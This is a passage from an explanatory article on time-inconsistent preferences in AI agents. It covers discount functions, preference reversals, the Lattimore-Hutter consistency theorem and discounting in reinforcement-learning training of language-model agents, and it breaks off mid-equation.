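# Time-inconsistent preferences in AI agents and what they mean for commitments

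## What are time-inconsistent preferences?

An agent (a person, an animal or a computer program that chooses between actions) has time-inconsistent preferences if the plan that is best by its preferences now may not be best when the time comes to carry it out. For example, it may decide on Monday what to do on Tuesday, learn nothing new overnight, and on Tuesday prefer to do something else. Economists have studied the problem since the 1950s, mostly in saving, self-control and procrastination. Artificial intelligence researchers took it up later, since the programs they build also have to weigh rewards that arrive at different times.

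Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) give an example in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a human's.) An agent knows on Monday that on Tuesday it will have to choose between a payment of 16 that day and a payment of 30 on Wednesday. To value a payment t days away, it multiplies the sum by 1/(1+t).

| | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday | Agent prefers |
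|---|---|---|---|
| Seen from Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | 30 |
| Seen from Tuesday | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 | 16 |

On Monday the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum, but on Tuesday it takes the smaller one. The sums, the dates and the agent's rule for valuing delay are the same on both days. Only the time left until each payment has changed, which doubles the value the agent places on the 16 and raises the value it places on the 30 by half. A switch caused only by the passage of time is called a preference reversal.

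### Discount functions

In research on artificial agents, a reward is a number that the agent receives after an action, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each situation. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, over which the rewards add up. Because rewards arrive at different steps, the agent also needs a discount function d(t), the weight it gives now to a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. The value of a course of action is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by its weight.

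Three discount functions come up often. The quasi-hyperbolic numbers below come from *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997), which used them to draw the curve.

| Discount function | Formula | Weights at t = 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | d(t) = γ^t | 1, 0.90, 0.81, 0.73 (γ = 0.9) |
| Hyperbolic | d(t) = 1/(1 + kt) | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 (k = 1) |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | d(0) = 1, then d(t) = βδ^t | 1, 0.59, 0.59, 0.58 (β = 0.6, δ = 0.99) |

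Under exponential discounting, each further step of delay cuts value by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the first step cuts value by half, the second by a third of what is left, and the third by a quarter of what is left, so the curve falls steeply at first and slowly later. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting puts all of the extra steepness in the first step and is exponential after that. Its parameter β measures present bias, the extra weight on immediate rewards. The further β falls below 1, the stronger the bias.

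A little algebra shows why an exponential agent never switches in the 16-or-30 choice. On Monday it prefers to wait if

γ² × 30 > γ × 16.

Dividing both sides by γ gives

γ × 30 > 16,

which is exactly the condition for preferring to wait on Tuesday. One condition governs both days, so the two days cannot disagree. An agent with γ above 16/30, about 0.53, waits, and an agent with γ below that takes the 16 and was always going to.

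A quasi-hyperbolic agent can change its preference between the same two payments. On Monday both payments are in the future, so both are multiplied by β, which cancels, and the agent compares 16 with 30δ. On Tuesday the payment of 16 is immediate and is no longer multiplied by β, but the payment of 30 still is, so the agent compares 16 with 30βδ. Its preference reverses whenever 16/30 is between βδ and δ. For example, if δ = 0.95 and β = 0.5, the agent prefers the 30 on Monday, when the payments are worth 7.6 and about 13.5, and the 16 on Tuesday, when they are worth 16 and 14.25.

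Even a much weaker bias can cause a reversal when the two options are close. *Present bias examples*, by the behavioural economist Jason Collins, describes an agent with β and δ both at 0.95. The agent prefers $110 in two weeks to $100 in one week, because their discounted values are 94.31 and 90.25. A week later it prefers the $100, by 100 to 99.28. But even a strongly hyperbolic agent keeps to most of its plans. If the sooner payment is 16, the agent in the Monday example reverses only when the later payment is between 24 and 32. Below 24 it never plans to wait, and above 32 it waits as planned. Only the exponential function rules out reversals in every possible choice, as the next section discusses.

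### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

When an agent's preferences reverse, what it does also depends on what it expects itself to do later and on whether it acts on its present preferences or its earlier ones. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines three types of agent, which behave as follows in the 16-or-30 choice.

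- **Naive.** On Monday the agent plans to wait for the 30 and expects to keep to the plan. On Tuesday it takes the 16.
- **Sophisticated.** On Monday the agent would also like to wait, but it predicts correctly that it will take the 16. If someone offered on Monday to remove Tuesday's option, it would pay up to 2 for the service, the difference between 10 and 8. If nobody offers, it takes the 16.
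- **Resolute.** On Monday the agent plans to wait. On Tuesday the 16 looks better to it, by 16 to 15, and it waits anyway, because it goes on acting by Monday's valuation.

The naive agent is wrong about its own future preferences, not about the world. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) write in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that such an agent "models its future self" as valuing the options just as its present self does.

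On Tuesday the naive and the sophisticated agent do the same thing, so an observer needs an earlier decision to tell them apart. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Joining gives a reward of −1 now, exercising gives −16 at the next step, and the benefit of exercising gives 30 one step later. The agent can go home at any point for a reward of 0. With the discount function d(t) = 1/(1+t), joining and then exercising is initially worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, which is worse than going home. The naive agent therefore joins but never exercises. The sophisticated agent predicts this and does not join. The resolute agent joins and exercises. Skalse and Abate prove that the three definitions pick out the same policies under exponential discounting.

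Naivety also leads to procrastination. Miller and Yampolskiy describe someone who always prefers to play video games today and clean the room tomorrow, and who sincerely believes each day that they will clean it the next. A sophisticated person with the same preferences might clean half the room today, or promise a roommate $1,000 if it is still dirty tomorrow night.

### Where the idea came from

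Paul Samuelson proposed the exponential formula in 1937 and stressed, in a passage that Miller and Yampolskiy quote, that its assumptions were arbitrary. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist R. H. Strotz (1956, often cited as 1955) then argued that a person who has chosen the best spending plan and is free to reconsider it later will generally abandon it, even if all their expectations about future desires and means come true.

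A person can give a date more or less weight because of which date it is or because of how far away it is. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne on 26 September. A drinker who cares about that date because it is a birthday gives it the same weight as it approaches, while one who discounts it because it is far off gives it more weight as it gets closer. Only discounting by distance can make tomorrow's plan conflict with today's. People who overlook the conflict become what Strotz called spendthrifts. People who notice it can "precommit", by closing off later options or attaching a penalty to them, or they can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow.

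Strotz supposed that most people overvalue what is near, but his evidence was everyday cases such as Christmas savings clubs and resolutions that start next month. Measurements came from animal laboratories. George Ainslie, the psychiatrist who did most to connect this work with human self-control, traces it to experiments in which pigeons pecked at two keys for grain. The pigeons divided their pecks in proportion to how often each key delivered grain and how much it delivered, and in inverse proportion to the delay. If value varies inversely with delay, the discount curve is a hyperbola, and the curves for a small early reward and a large late one can cross.

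Economists found the hyperbolic formula awkward to calculate with. Phelps and Pollak had devised a quasi-hyperbolic form in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next, and Laibson applied it to the conflict between one person's present and future selves. This form keeps the sharp drop in value between the present and the next period, along with most of the convenience of the exponential formula.

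The most cited human experiment is by Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*. They offered 36 subjects choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. They kept the time between the two rewards fixed and varied how far off both were. As both delays shrank, 34 of the 36 switched from the larger reward to the smaller. Green and colleagues had reported the same tendency a year earlier, with choices such as $20 now or $50 in three months. Collins recounts in *Exponential discounting anomalies* that adding the same delay to both sums moved people towards the $50.

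### What only looks like a reversal

Four other things can produce similar behaviour, and each calls for a different check.

Steep but steady impatience is the easiest to rule out. An exponential agent with γ = 0.5 values the two payments at 8 and 7.5 on Monday and at 16 and 15 on Tuesday. Its Tuesday values are identical to the hyperbolic agent's, and it also takes the 16, but unlike the hyperbolic agent, it never planned on Monday to wait. Someone who sees only Tuesday's choice therefore cannot tell the two agents apart.

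Random choice is another possible explanation for these reversals. An agent that chooses almost at random between options of similar value will often contradict its earlier answer, but it should do so in both directions. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture notes by the economist Mark Dean (2022), describes an experiment in which thirsty subjects' choices shifted in one direction. Offered juice now or twice as much in five minutes, 60% took the juice now, but when both options were delayed by a further 20 minutes, only 30% chose the smaller amount. Noise can also make choices look present-biased, however. Dean describes a model by Gabaix and Laibson in which an agent does not discount at all but perceives a reward less clearly the further off it is. The agent sensibly adjusts its estimate of a distant reward towards its prior guess, and on average this adjustment follows the hyperbolic formula.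 Its choices look present-biased even though only its information changes as the reward gets closer.

Ordinary new information causes more trouble in practice. In a well-known study by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but about 20% did when they could choose again on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2021) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that this pattern can occur without present bias. Suppose that on the day a person has a one-in-five chance of feeling gorged, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5, and otherwise prefers the unhealthy one by 1. A week ahead, the healthy snack is better by 0.2 on average, so a person who cannot predict how they will feel picks it. On the day, four people in five switch to the unhealthy snack, even though their preferences are consistent over time.

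Strack and Taubinsky prove that for a broad class of choices only one pattern refutes consistency: the later ranking of some pair of options must be the opposite of the earlier one with certainty, whatever the person has learned in between. Real data seldom look like that. In an invented data set about dividing up a job of work, they could make the estimate of β come out anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17 by changing what they assumed about the cost of effort and about what the worker learns when. (A value above 1 would mean a bias towards the future.)

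Lastly, an agent's goals may change. If a programmer rewrites an agent's rewards on Monday night and the agent then drops Monday's plan, the cause is the rewriting. In the 16-or-30 case, the agent's goals stay the same and it applies one discount function on both days. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested for this difference with first-year economics students. They chose between an immediate payment and a slightly different one a week later, then made the same choice with the earlier payment four weeks away. Four weeks later, when that payment was immediate, they made the second choice again. Researchers could then compare a student's answers about near and far dates on one day, and the student's plan with the eventual choice.

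The two comparisons often disagreed. At least half of the students were time-consistent, but about a quarter of those had treated near and far dates differently on the first day. Of the students who departed from their plans, about half had treated near and far dates alike, so present bias cannot explain their change of mind. Halevy suggests that some of them had not foreseen how much they would need the cash. Kirby and Herrnstein's figure of 34 out of 36 came from varying the delays they offered. It is therefore strong evidence about the shape of people's discounting, but weaker evidence that the same people would abandon a plan as its date arrived.

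### Is inconsistency irrational?

In economics, an agent counts as rational if it can rank any two options (its preferences are complete), its rankings do not run in circles (they are transitive), and it picks the option it ranks highest. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that a time-inconsistent agent can meet all three conditions. In their example, the agent's ranking on Monday is complete and transitive and puts the 30 above the 16. On Tuesday it has a different complete and transitive ranking, which puts the 16 on top, and it acts on that ranking. They argue that an agent is not irrational for ranking things differently at two dates, just as two people are not irrational for ranking things differently from each other. Strotz also saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person at odds with a later self, and added that it would be irrational to obey an old plan just because it was once the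 best.

The opposing view is based on the combined effect of such choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a woman who wants a decent retirement but prefers one more trivial indulgence whenever a contribution is due. Each choice follows her preference at the time, but together they may leave her with a life very different from the one she wanted. The comparison with two separate people fits her badly, because she will have to live on the pension herself. According to the entry, this argument applies only to agents with large concerns that last through time, and inconsistency may be inevitable for an agent too fragmented to have any.

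Some philosophers conclude that rationality can require an agent to be resolute. Michael Bratman holds that adopting a plan creates some rational pressure to keep it, and that an agent should consider how it will see matters at the plan's end. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further and evaluate how the agent deliberates instead of its individual acts. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle raises an objection to their view. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a mildly harmful toxin the next afternoon. The billionaire pays before the time for drinking, so drinking achieves nothing. Gauthier and McClennen accept that a person who was right to form the plan should drink, and many readers take that as a reason to reject the theory.

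The naive agent is easier to call irrational. In the gym example it pays a fee and gets nothing for it, which is worse than never joining by the standards of either date. Its mistake is a false forecast, and Strotz too thought that a rational person must take the coming conflict into account. The sophisticated agent doesn't make this mistake but still ends up with 16 when on Monday it wanted 30. Calling that irrational requires a reason to put Monday's ranking above Tuesday's, and completeness and transitivity do not provide one. Strotz tentatively offered one for humans. He suggested that people judge well between two future dates as long as neither is close, so plans that begin a couple of years from now deserve some trust. Miller and Yampolskiy don't say which day's ranking should take priority, but they note that on Monday the agent cannot be indifferent to the outcome. It values the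 30 more at that point, so it has a motive to restrict what it can do on Tuesday, or to alter its own preferences if it can.

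## Which discount functions and time horizons cause reversals?

An agent's plans reverse when the relative weight it gives two future dates changes as time passes. In the 16-or-30 choice, an agent that discounts by 1/(1+t) weights Tuesday 1.5 times as heavily as Wednesday when it looks ahead from Monday (1/2 against 1/3), but twice as heavily once Tuesday arrives (1 against 1/2). Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that such shifts are the only source of inconsistency for agents that add up weighted rewards.

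### The consistency theorem

Let w_k(t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward arriving at step t. This is more general than d(t), because the weight can now depend on the agent's age as well as on the delay. The agent is consistent if, in every possible environment, the plan that is best at step 1 is still best at every later step. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when, for each later step k, there is a number α_k such that

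w_k(t) = α_k × w_1(t) for every t from k onwards.

In other words, the later weights must be proportional to the original ones.

One half of the proof is that multiplying all the remaining weights by α_k also multiplies the value of every remaining plan by α_k, so the ranking of the plans stays the same.

For the other half, suppose that the ratio between the weights on two dates changes between step 1 and step k. Suppose also that the agent can choose between a reward on the first date and a reward on the second, sized so that it is indifferent at step 1. At step k the ratio is different, so the agent strictly prefers one of the two. If we make the other reward very slightly larger, the agent prefers the enlarged reward at step 1 but still prefers the unchanged one at step k, which is a reversal. A consistent agent must therefore keep the same ratio between the weights on every pair of dates,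 which it can do only by scaling all its weights by the same number.

Strotz's result from the 1950s follows in a few lines. If weights depend on delay alone, a reward that has weight d(t+1) at one step has weight d(t) at the next. The theorem then requires

d(t) = α × d(t+1) for every t,

so each weight is 1/α times the one before it. Since d(0) = 1, this gives d(t) = γ^t with γ = 1/α. Exponential discounting is thus the only consistent rule that depends on delay alone. (No discounting at all is the special case γ = 1.)

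The condition "on delay alone" is essential because an agent can use any list of weights without reversals if it attaches them to calendar dates and never moves them, as Strotz's birthday drinker does. The resolute agent does this by keeping Monday's weights on Tuesday.

Economists distinguish between stationarity, time invariance and time consistency. Preferences are stationary if, on a given day, delaying two rewards equally never changes which one the agent prefers. They are time-invariant, in the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's wording, if an agent that today prefers X in n units of time to Y in m units will have the same preference k units from now, with the delays counted from that later date. Millner and Heal (2018) point out in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that any two of these properties imply the third. An agent whose discounting is not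 exponential can therefore be consistent only if its preferences also depend on the date or on its own age.

### Moving horizon and fixed end

Some agents weight rewards equally up to a time limit and ignore any after it. Such an agent's consistency depends on whether the limit moves. The table shows the weights for an agent with a moving two-step horizon and for one with a fixed end after step 3.

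| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving horizon, seen from step 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving horizon, seen from step 2 | past | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed end, seen from step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed end, seen from step 2 | past | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that plans to a fixed end is consistent because the weights on the remaining steps never change. With a moving horizon, step 3 has a weight of 0 at first and later a weight of 1, the same as step 2. Scaling the weights can't produce that change, so the agent is inconsistent.

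In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, preference reversals leave an agent with no reward. At each step, the agent can either wait, which earns nothing, or collect a reward, which it can do only once. The reward is 1/2 on step 1, 2/3 on step 2, 3/4 on step 3 and so on. The agent has a horizon of two steps, so on step 1 it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 on the next step. It waits and plans to collect on step 2. On step 2 its horizon includes the 3/4 on step 3, so it waits again. It keeps waiting at every step, although each plan it made would have earned at least 2/3.

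A longer horizon would not help, because an agent that looked 1,000 steps ahead would always see the largest payment at the far edge of its view and would never reach that edge. An agent with a fixed end after step 10 waits until step 10 and collects 10/11. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 and no limit on its horizon values the first four payments at 0.50, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.58, so it plans to cash in on step 3. At step 3, taking 0.75 immediately is better than waiting a step for a payment worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it follows its plan.

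Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious inconsistency seems rare in these programs, presumably because few games reward endless delay in this way.

They also put a limit on how much an agent can lose if its weights are nearly consistent. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let D(k, j) be the total difference between the agent's weights at step k and at step j, added up over all the dates that are still to come at both. The loss is the gap between the best plan and what the agent really does, with both valued by the weights of step 1. Then

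loss ≤ ε + D(1, T) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(T−1, T),

where T is the first step at which the best plan has no more than ε of its value still to come.

For the two-step agent the limit is 4, which is uninformative because its best plan is worth only 2/3. The limit is more useful for an exponential agent that saves computation by ignoring everything beyond the next 100 steps. With γ = 0.9, such an agent can lose at most about 0.0005, compared with the 10 that a reward of 1 at every step would be worth. Rounding errors in the weights are also harmless because they change the weights so little. But small differences can add up over a long life. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the weights of any two steps differ by a total of δ and the agent loses almost δ at every step, so the limit can't be made much tighter.

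### Episodes and hidden clocks

Most reinforcement learning agents train in episodes. If an agent counts only rewards within the current episode and knows when it ends, its horizon is fixed, and by the theorem it is consistent until the episode ends. When the next episode starts, the horizon moves to the end of that episode, and the agent gives positive weight to rewards it gave no weight a moment earlier. Suppose that on the last step of an episode an agent can spend a resource for a reward of 1, or keep it for the next episode, where it would bring 5. The agent spends it, but one step later, by its new weights, keeping it would have been better.

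This conflict has no effect in ordinary training because the environment resets after each episode, but it can have one when files, money or messages carry over to the next.

Agents often behave differently near a fixed time limit, which can look like a preference reversal even when the agent is following its original plan. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. The agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every later step. In a ten-step episode, the best plan from the start is to stay for nine steps and jump on the tenth.

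An agent that cannot see how much time is left cannot carry out this plan. All ten steps look the same to it, so the best it can do is never jump. At the time, popular benchmarks cut tasks off after a set number of steps without showing the agent the time remaining. The same situation therefore had a high value early in an episode and a low value late, and the agent learned an inaccurate average of the two. It chose poorly because it lacked information, while its preferences stayed consistent.

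Pardo and colleagues proposed two remedies. If the time limit is a real part of the task, the agent should see the time remaining. They tested this on 19 simulated control tasks, and agents that could see the time remaining did clearly better on many of them than agents that couldn't. One such agent, a one-legged hopping robot, learned to throw itself forward in its last moments to gain distance. If the limit exists only to make training convenient, the training algorithm should add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed the cut-off. With this correction, a robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. Both remedies give the agent time-consistent preferences, because it has either a fixed end that it can see or exponential discounting with no end.

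### Several objectives at once

Reversals can also arise when an agent combines objectives that are each perfectly consistent. Suppose it averages two exponential discount functions, one with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 0.5. Its weights are then

d(t) = (0.9^t + 0.5^t) / 2,

which gives 1, 0.70, 0.53 and 0.43 for the first four steps. Each weight is a larger share of the one before it: 70%, then 76%, then 81%. Offer this agent a reward of 1, or a reward of 1.37 one step later.

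| | Reward of 1 | Reward of 1.37, one step later | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller reward available now | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.37 × 0.70 = 0.96 | 1 |
| Both one step further off | 1 × 0.70 = 0.70 | 1.37 × 0.53 = 0.73 | 1.37 |

The agent plans to wait for the 1.37 but then takes the 1. The impatient objective has little influence over distant choices because it gives them so little weight. As the choice gets closer, that objective counts for more and reverses the plan.

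*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that can either play or work on each step. Playing gives a reward of 0.5, which the agent discounts with γ = 0.5, and working gives a reward of 0.3, which it discounts with γ = 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted values together.

| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
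| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But the next day the agent faces the same four values and makes the same choice, so it plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no fixed way of combining objectives with different discount factors can avoid reversals while meeting some mild requirements. The combined preferences must rank gambles by expected value, and they must be indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is. The method must also work for any set of objectives, and each objective must make some difference. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the first two requirements force the combined value to be a weighted sum of the objectives' values, with fixed weights. If today's ranking of tomorrow's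 actions must also match tomorrow's, the combined discount factor has to equal that of every objective, which is impossible when the objectives' discount factors differ. A household robot serving a couple could run into this, since two people may not be equally patient.

The agent can avoid this reversal by letting the weights depend on what has already happened. After each step, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after one day of play the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from then on is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more before working is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working. It has to remember only one extra number for each objective. The combined reward now depends on this memory as well as on the present situation and action, which is what "non-Markovian"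 in the title refers to.

Under this remedy, the weights on the first day determine everything that follows, and the impatient objective's influence fades to almost nothing. If the people whom the agent serves change their minds, a fully consistent agent goes on serving their old preferences. Pitis takes this drawback seriously and suggests letting the influence of past weights decay. In one simulation, preferences shift over ten steps towards occasional play. By the standards of the first day, an agent that gives its past weights no influence achieves a value of 2.635, and a fully consistent agent achieves 3.200. With slow decay, later preferences count, and the agent plays once, works for 23 steps and then plays on every tenth step. Its value is 3.163, about 1% below that of the fully consistent agent.

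Millner and Heal reach a similar conclusion about groups. A group in which no member dictates cannot have stationary preferences, but it can be consistent if its preferences depend on the date. They argue that date-dependent preferences are often the more attractive option.

### Hyperbolic discounting without reversals

An agent with a hyperbolic discount curve can still have consistent preferences. In 1998 Peter Sozou derived such a curve for an agent that has no impatience and discounts the future only because a promised reward might disappear.

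Suppose that the reward disappears at a constant rate λ, known as the hazard rate. The chance that it is still there after time t is e^(−λt), which is exponential discounting. Now suppose that the agent does not know λ. It thinks low rates more likely than high ones, and its beliefs follow the exponential density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has mean k. To find the overall chance that the reward survives until t, it averages over all possible rates:

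S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) uses a wider family of beliefs, the gamma distributions, which give 1/(1 + kt) raised to a power.

Whether the agent stays consistent depends on whether it learns. A reward that is still there after time s is evidence for a low hazard rate. An agent that updates on this by Bayes' rule lowers its expected rate from k to k/(1 + ks), and its weight on a reward at a later date t becomes S(t)/S(s). All of its weights have grown by the same factor, 1/S(s), so the agent is consistent.

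In the 16-or-30 choice with k = 1, the agent values the payments at 8 and 10 on Monday, just like the hyperbolic agent in the earlier example. On Tuesday neither offer has disappeared, so the agent gives Wednesday a weight of (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. It then values the 30 at 20, which is more than 16, so it waits. The earlier agent gave Wednesday a weight of only 1/2, as if it had learned nothing from the offers still being available.

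Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, conclude that Sozou's model cannot explain the reversals that interested Strotz. In their example, someone decides in February to do seven hours of tax work on 1 April instead of eight hours on 15 April. Under Sozou's model, this person should become more determined to do the work on the earlier date as April approaches and nobody has abolished the tax. Real people tend to put it off. Dasgupta and Maskin note that "hyperbolic discounting" can mean either treating near and distant pairs of rewards differently or changing one's view of a single pair as its dates approach. Halevy's experiment with students distinguished between the two. Sozou's agent discounts hyperbolically only in the first sense.

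*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) shows more generally that an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule is consistent exactly when its underlying impatience is exponential, whatever it believes about the risk. But uncertainty about the discount rate itself produces inconsistent choices, as in a model by the economist Martin Weitzman. The mixture of γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 shows why. If the two numbers are possible chances of surviving each step, surviving a step makes 0.9 more likely. The agent's weight on the next step then rises from 0.70 to 0.76, so the reward of 1.37 is worth 1.04 and the agent waits. If the two numbers are degrees of impatience, surviving a step is no evidence for either, and the weight stays at 0.70. Pitis's remedy makes the same calculation as Bayes' rule here, since both multiply the weight on each γ by that γ after every step.

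Dasgupta and Maskin also describe how an animal might come to have real reversals. A blackbird can wait by a raspberry bush, or by a blackberry bush that ripens later and offers more food. Either bush might ripen early. Each day without early ripening makes it less likely, which lowers the value of the blackberries more than that of the raspberries, so at some point the bird does well to switch to the raspberries because it has new information. But if evolution has turned this response into an urge, the bird will also switch when the ripening dates are certain, even though this leaves it worse off.

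### Discounting in the training of language model agents

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, each token (a word or part of a word) is usually one step, and each complete response is one episode. The reward normally arrives only at the end, for a correct final answer, for example. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that developers commonly set γ to 1, since every response has a finite length. This undiscounted, finite-horizon objective is time-consistent within the episode. A lower γ would greatly reduce the value of long answers. Even at γ = 0.999, a correct answer that takes 2,000 tokens would be worth only about 14% of its undiscounted reward.

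For agents that work through many rounds of tool use, the discounting step can be a whole turn instead of a token, and some training methods do discount. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model trained on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday tasks across several apps. The training method reruns the task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any progress. The paper compared γ = 1 with γ = 0.95, using three training runs in each condition.

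Without discounting, the agents completed 71.5%, 78.2% and 78.7% of the standard test tasks, from the smallest model to the largest. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, they completed 68.5%, 68.2% and 65.1%. The gap grew from 3 points for the smallest model to 13.6 for the largest, although the largest model's results with discounting varied a lot between runs. An older method, GiGPO, uses γ = 0.95 by default. Removing the discount (γ = 1) barely changed its score on the smallest model but raised its score on the largest from 57.0% to 74.4%.

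Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call a length tax. Adding a turn that changes nothing delays every later reward by one turn, so earlier turns get 5% (1 − γ) less credit for those rewards. The first turn of a successful attempt gets 0.31 of the final reward if the attempt takes 24 turns, and 0.21 if it takes 31. When all the attempts at a task succeeded, the shortest one had the highest average credit in more than 90% of cases. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, this happened in 5% to 16% of cases.

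The agents learned to take fewer turns, including turns that they needed. These are the results for the middle-sized model:

| Task difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

On the hard tasks, the discounted agent took about a quarter fewer turns and succeeded half as often.

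This experiment is evidence about impatience and does not show reversals. Discounting with γ = 0.95 is exponential, so on its own it gives an agent no reason to abandon a plan. However, the discounted version of the method adds an undiscounted score for each whole attempt to a discounted score for each turn, and Ma and colleagues point out that the two scores then correspond to different objectives. Such mixtures can produce reversals, but the researchers measured success and length, not whether the agents kept to their plans.

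Discounting can also be uneven without being inconsistent. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) describes a training method that discounts more steeply after passages where the model was unsure which token to write next. Each token's weight is the product of the discount factors up to that point, so the ratio between the weights of two later tokens depends only on the text between them and stays the same as the response progresses. These weights apply to training updates, so they need not become the model's own preferences about time. But the same pattern applied to rewards would pass Lattimore and Hutter's test, because varying discount factors cause no reversals as long as the agent applies the same factor to a given step no matter when it evaluates that step.

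## How does a reinforcement learning agent act when its preferences reverse?

Most reinforcement learning methods search for an optimal policy, which collects at least as much discounted reward as any other policy, whatever situation the agent starts from. An agent whose preferences reverse may have no such policy. In the gym example from the first section, the best plan at the start is to join and exercise, but once the agent has joined, going home is better. The agent's designer therefore has to decide whether it should act on its earlier or its later preferences. Naive, resolute and sophisticated agents handle this conflict in three different ways.

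### Three replacements for the optimal policy

Skalse and Abate define the three types using V^n, the expected value of following a policy from some point onwards when discounting starts at n instead of 0. The next reward then has weight d(n), the one after it d(n+1), and so on.

- A policy is resolute if, after any n steps, no other policy has a higher V^n. The weights carry on from the start of the episode.
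- A policy is naive if every action it takes is the first action of some policy that maximises V^0 from that point. The discounting restarts at each step, and the agent may never carry out the rest of the plan.
- A policy is sophisticated if every action it takes maximises V^0, given that the same policy will also choose all the later actions.

The table applies these definitions to the gym, where joining gives −1, exercising gives −16, the benefit gives 30 and d(t) = 1/(1+t).

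| Agent | Exercising, after joining | Joining, at the start | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | −8 + 10 = 2 | −1 + 2 = 1 | Joins and exercises |
| Naive | −16 + 15 = −1 | 1, if it exercised | Joins, then goes home |
| Sophisticated | −16 + 15 = −1 | −1, since it would go home | Goes home at once |

Skalse and Abate prove that all three kinds of policy exist in any task with a length limit. A resolute agent may also need to track how much time has passed. In another of their examples, an agent can take a reward of 2 now or a reward of 3 one step later. If the episode begins with this choice, the rewards are worth 2 and 1.5, so the agent takes the 2. If the choice comes two steps into the episode, they are worth 2/3 and 3/4, so the agent waits for the 3. The situation is otherwise the same, so a resolute agent that didn't track time would sometimes choose wrongly. Naive and sophisticated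 agents don't need to track time, because they restart the discounting at every step.

### Why the Bellman recursion fails

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually avoid adding up whole episodes. They use the Bellman recursion, which computes the value of a state from the value of the state that follows it:

V(now) = reward + γ × V(next).

An agent can therefore improve its estimate after every step. Q-learning, one of the most widely used methods, updates its estimate of Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

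The gym example shows how the recursion fails under hyperbolic discounting. Joining gives a reward of −1, and exercising afterwards has a value of −1 when the agent gets there. The whole plan is worth 1 at the start, so the recursion would require 1 = −1 + γ × (−1), which gives γ = −2, but a discount factor cannot be negative. The correct calculation uses the later rewards as valued from the start, which total −8 + 10 = 2. The agent cannot get this 2 by scaling the −1, because one more step of delay halves the exercise penalty, from −16 to −8, but reduces the benefit by only a third, from 15 to 10.

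Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, trace the failure to one property. Let D(s, t) be the weight that the agent gives at time s to a reward at time t. The recursion works if

D(s, t) = D(s, u) × D(u, t)

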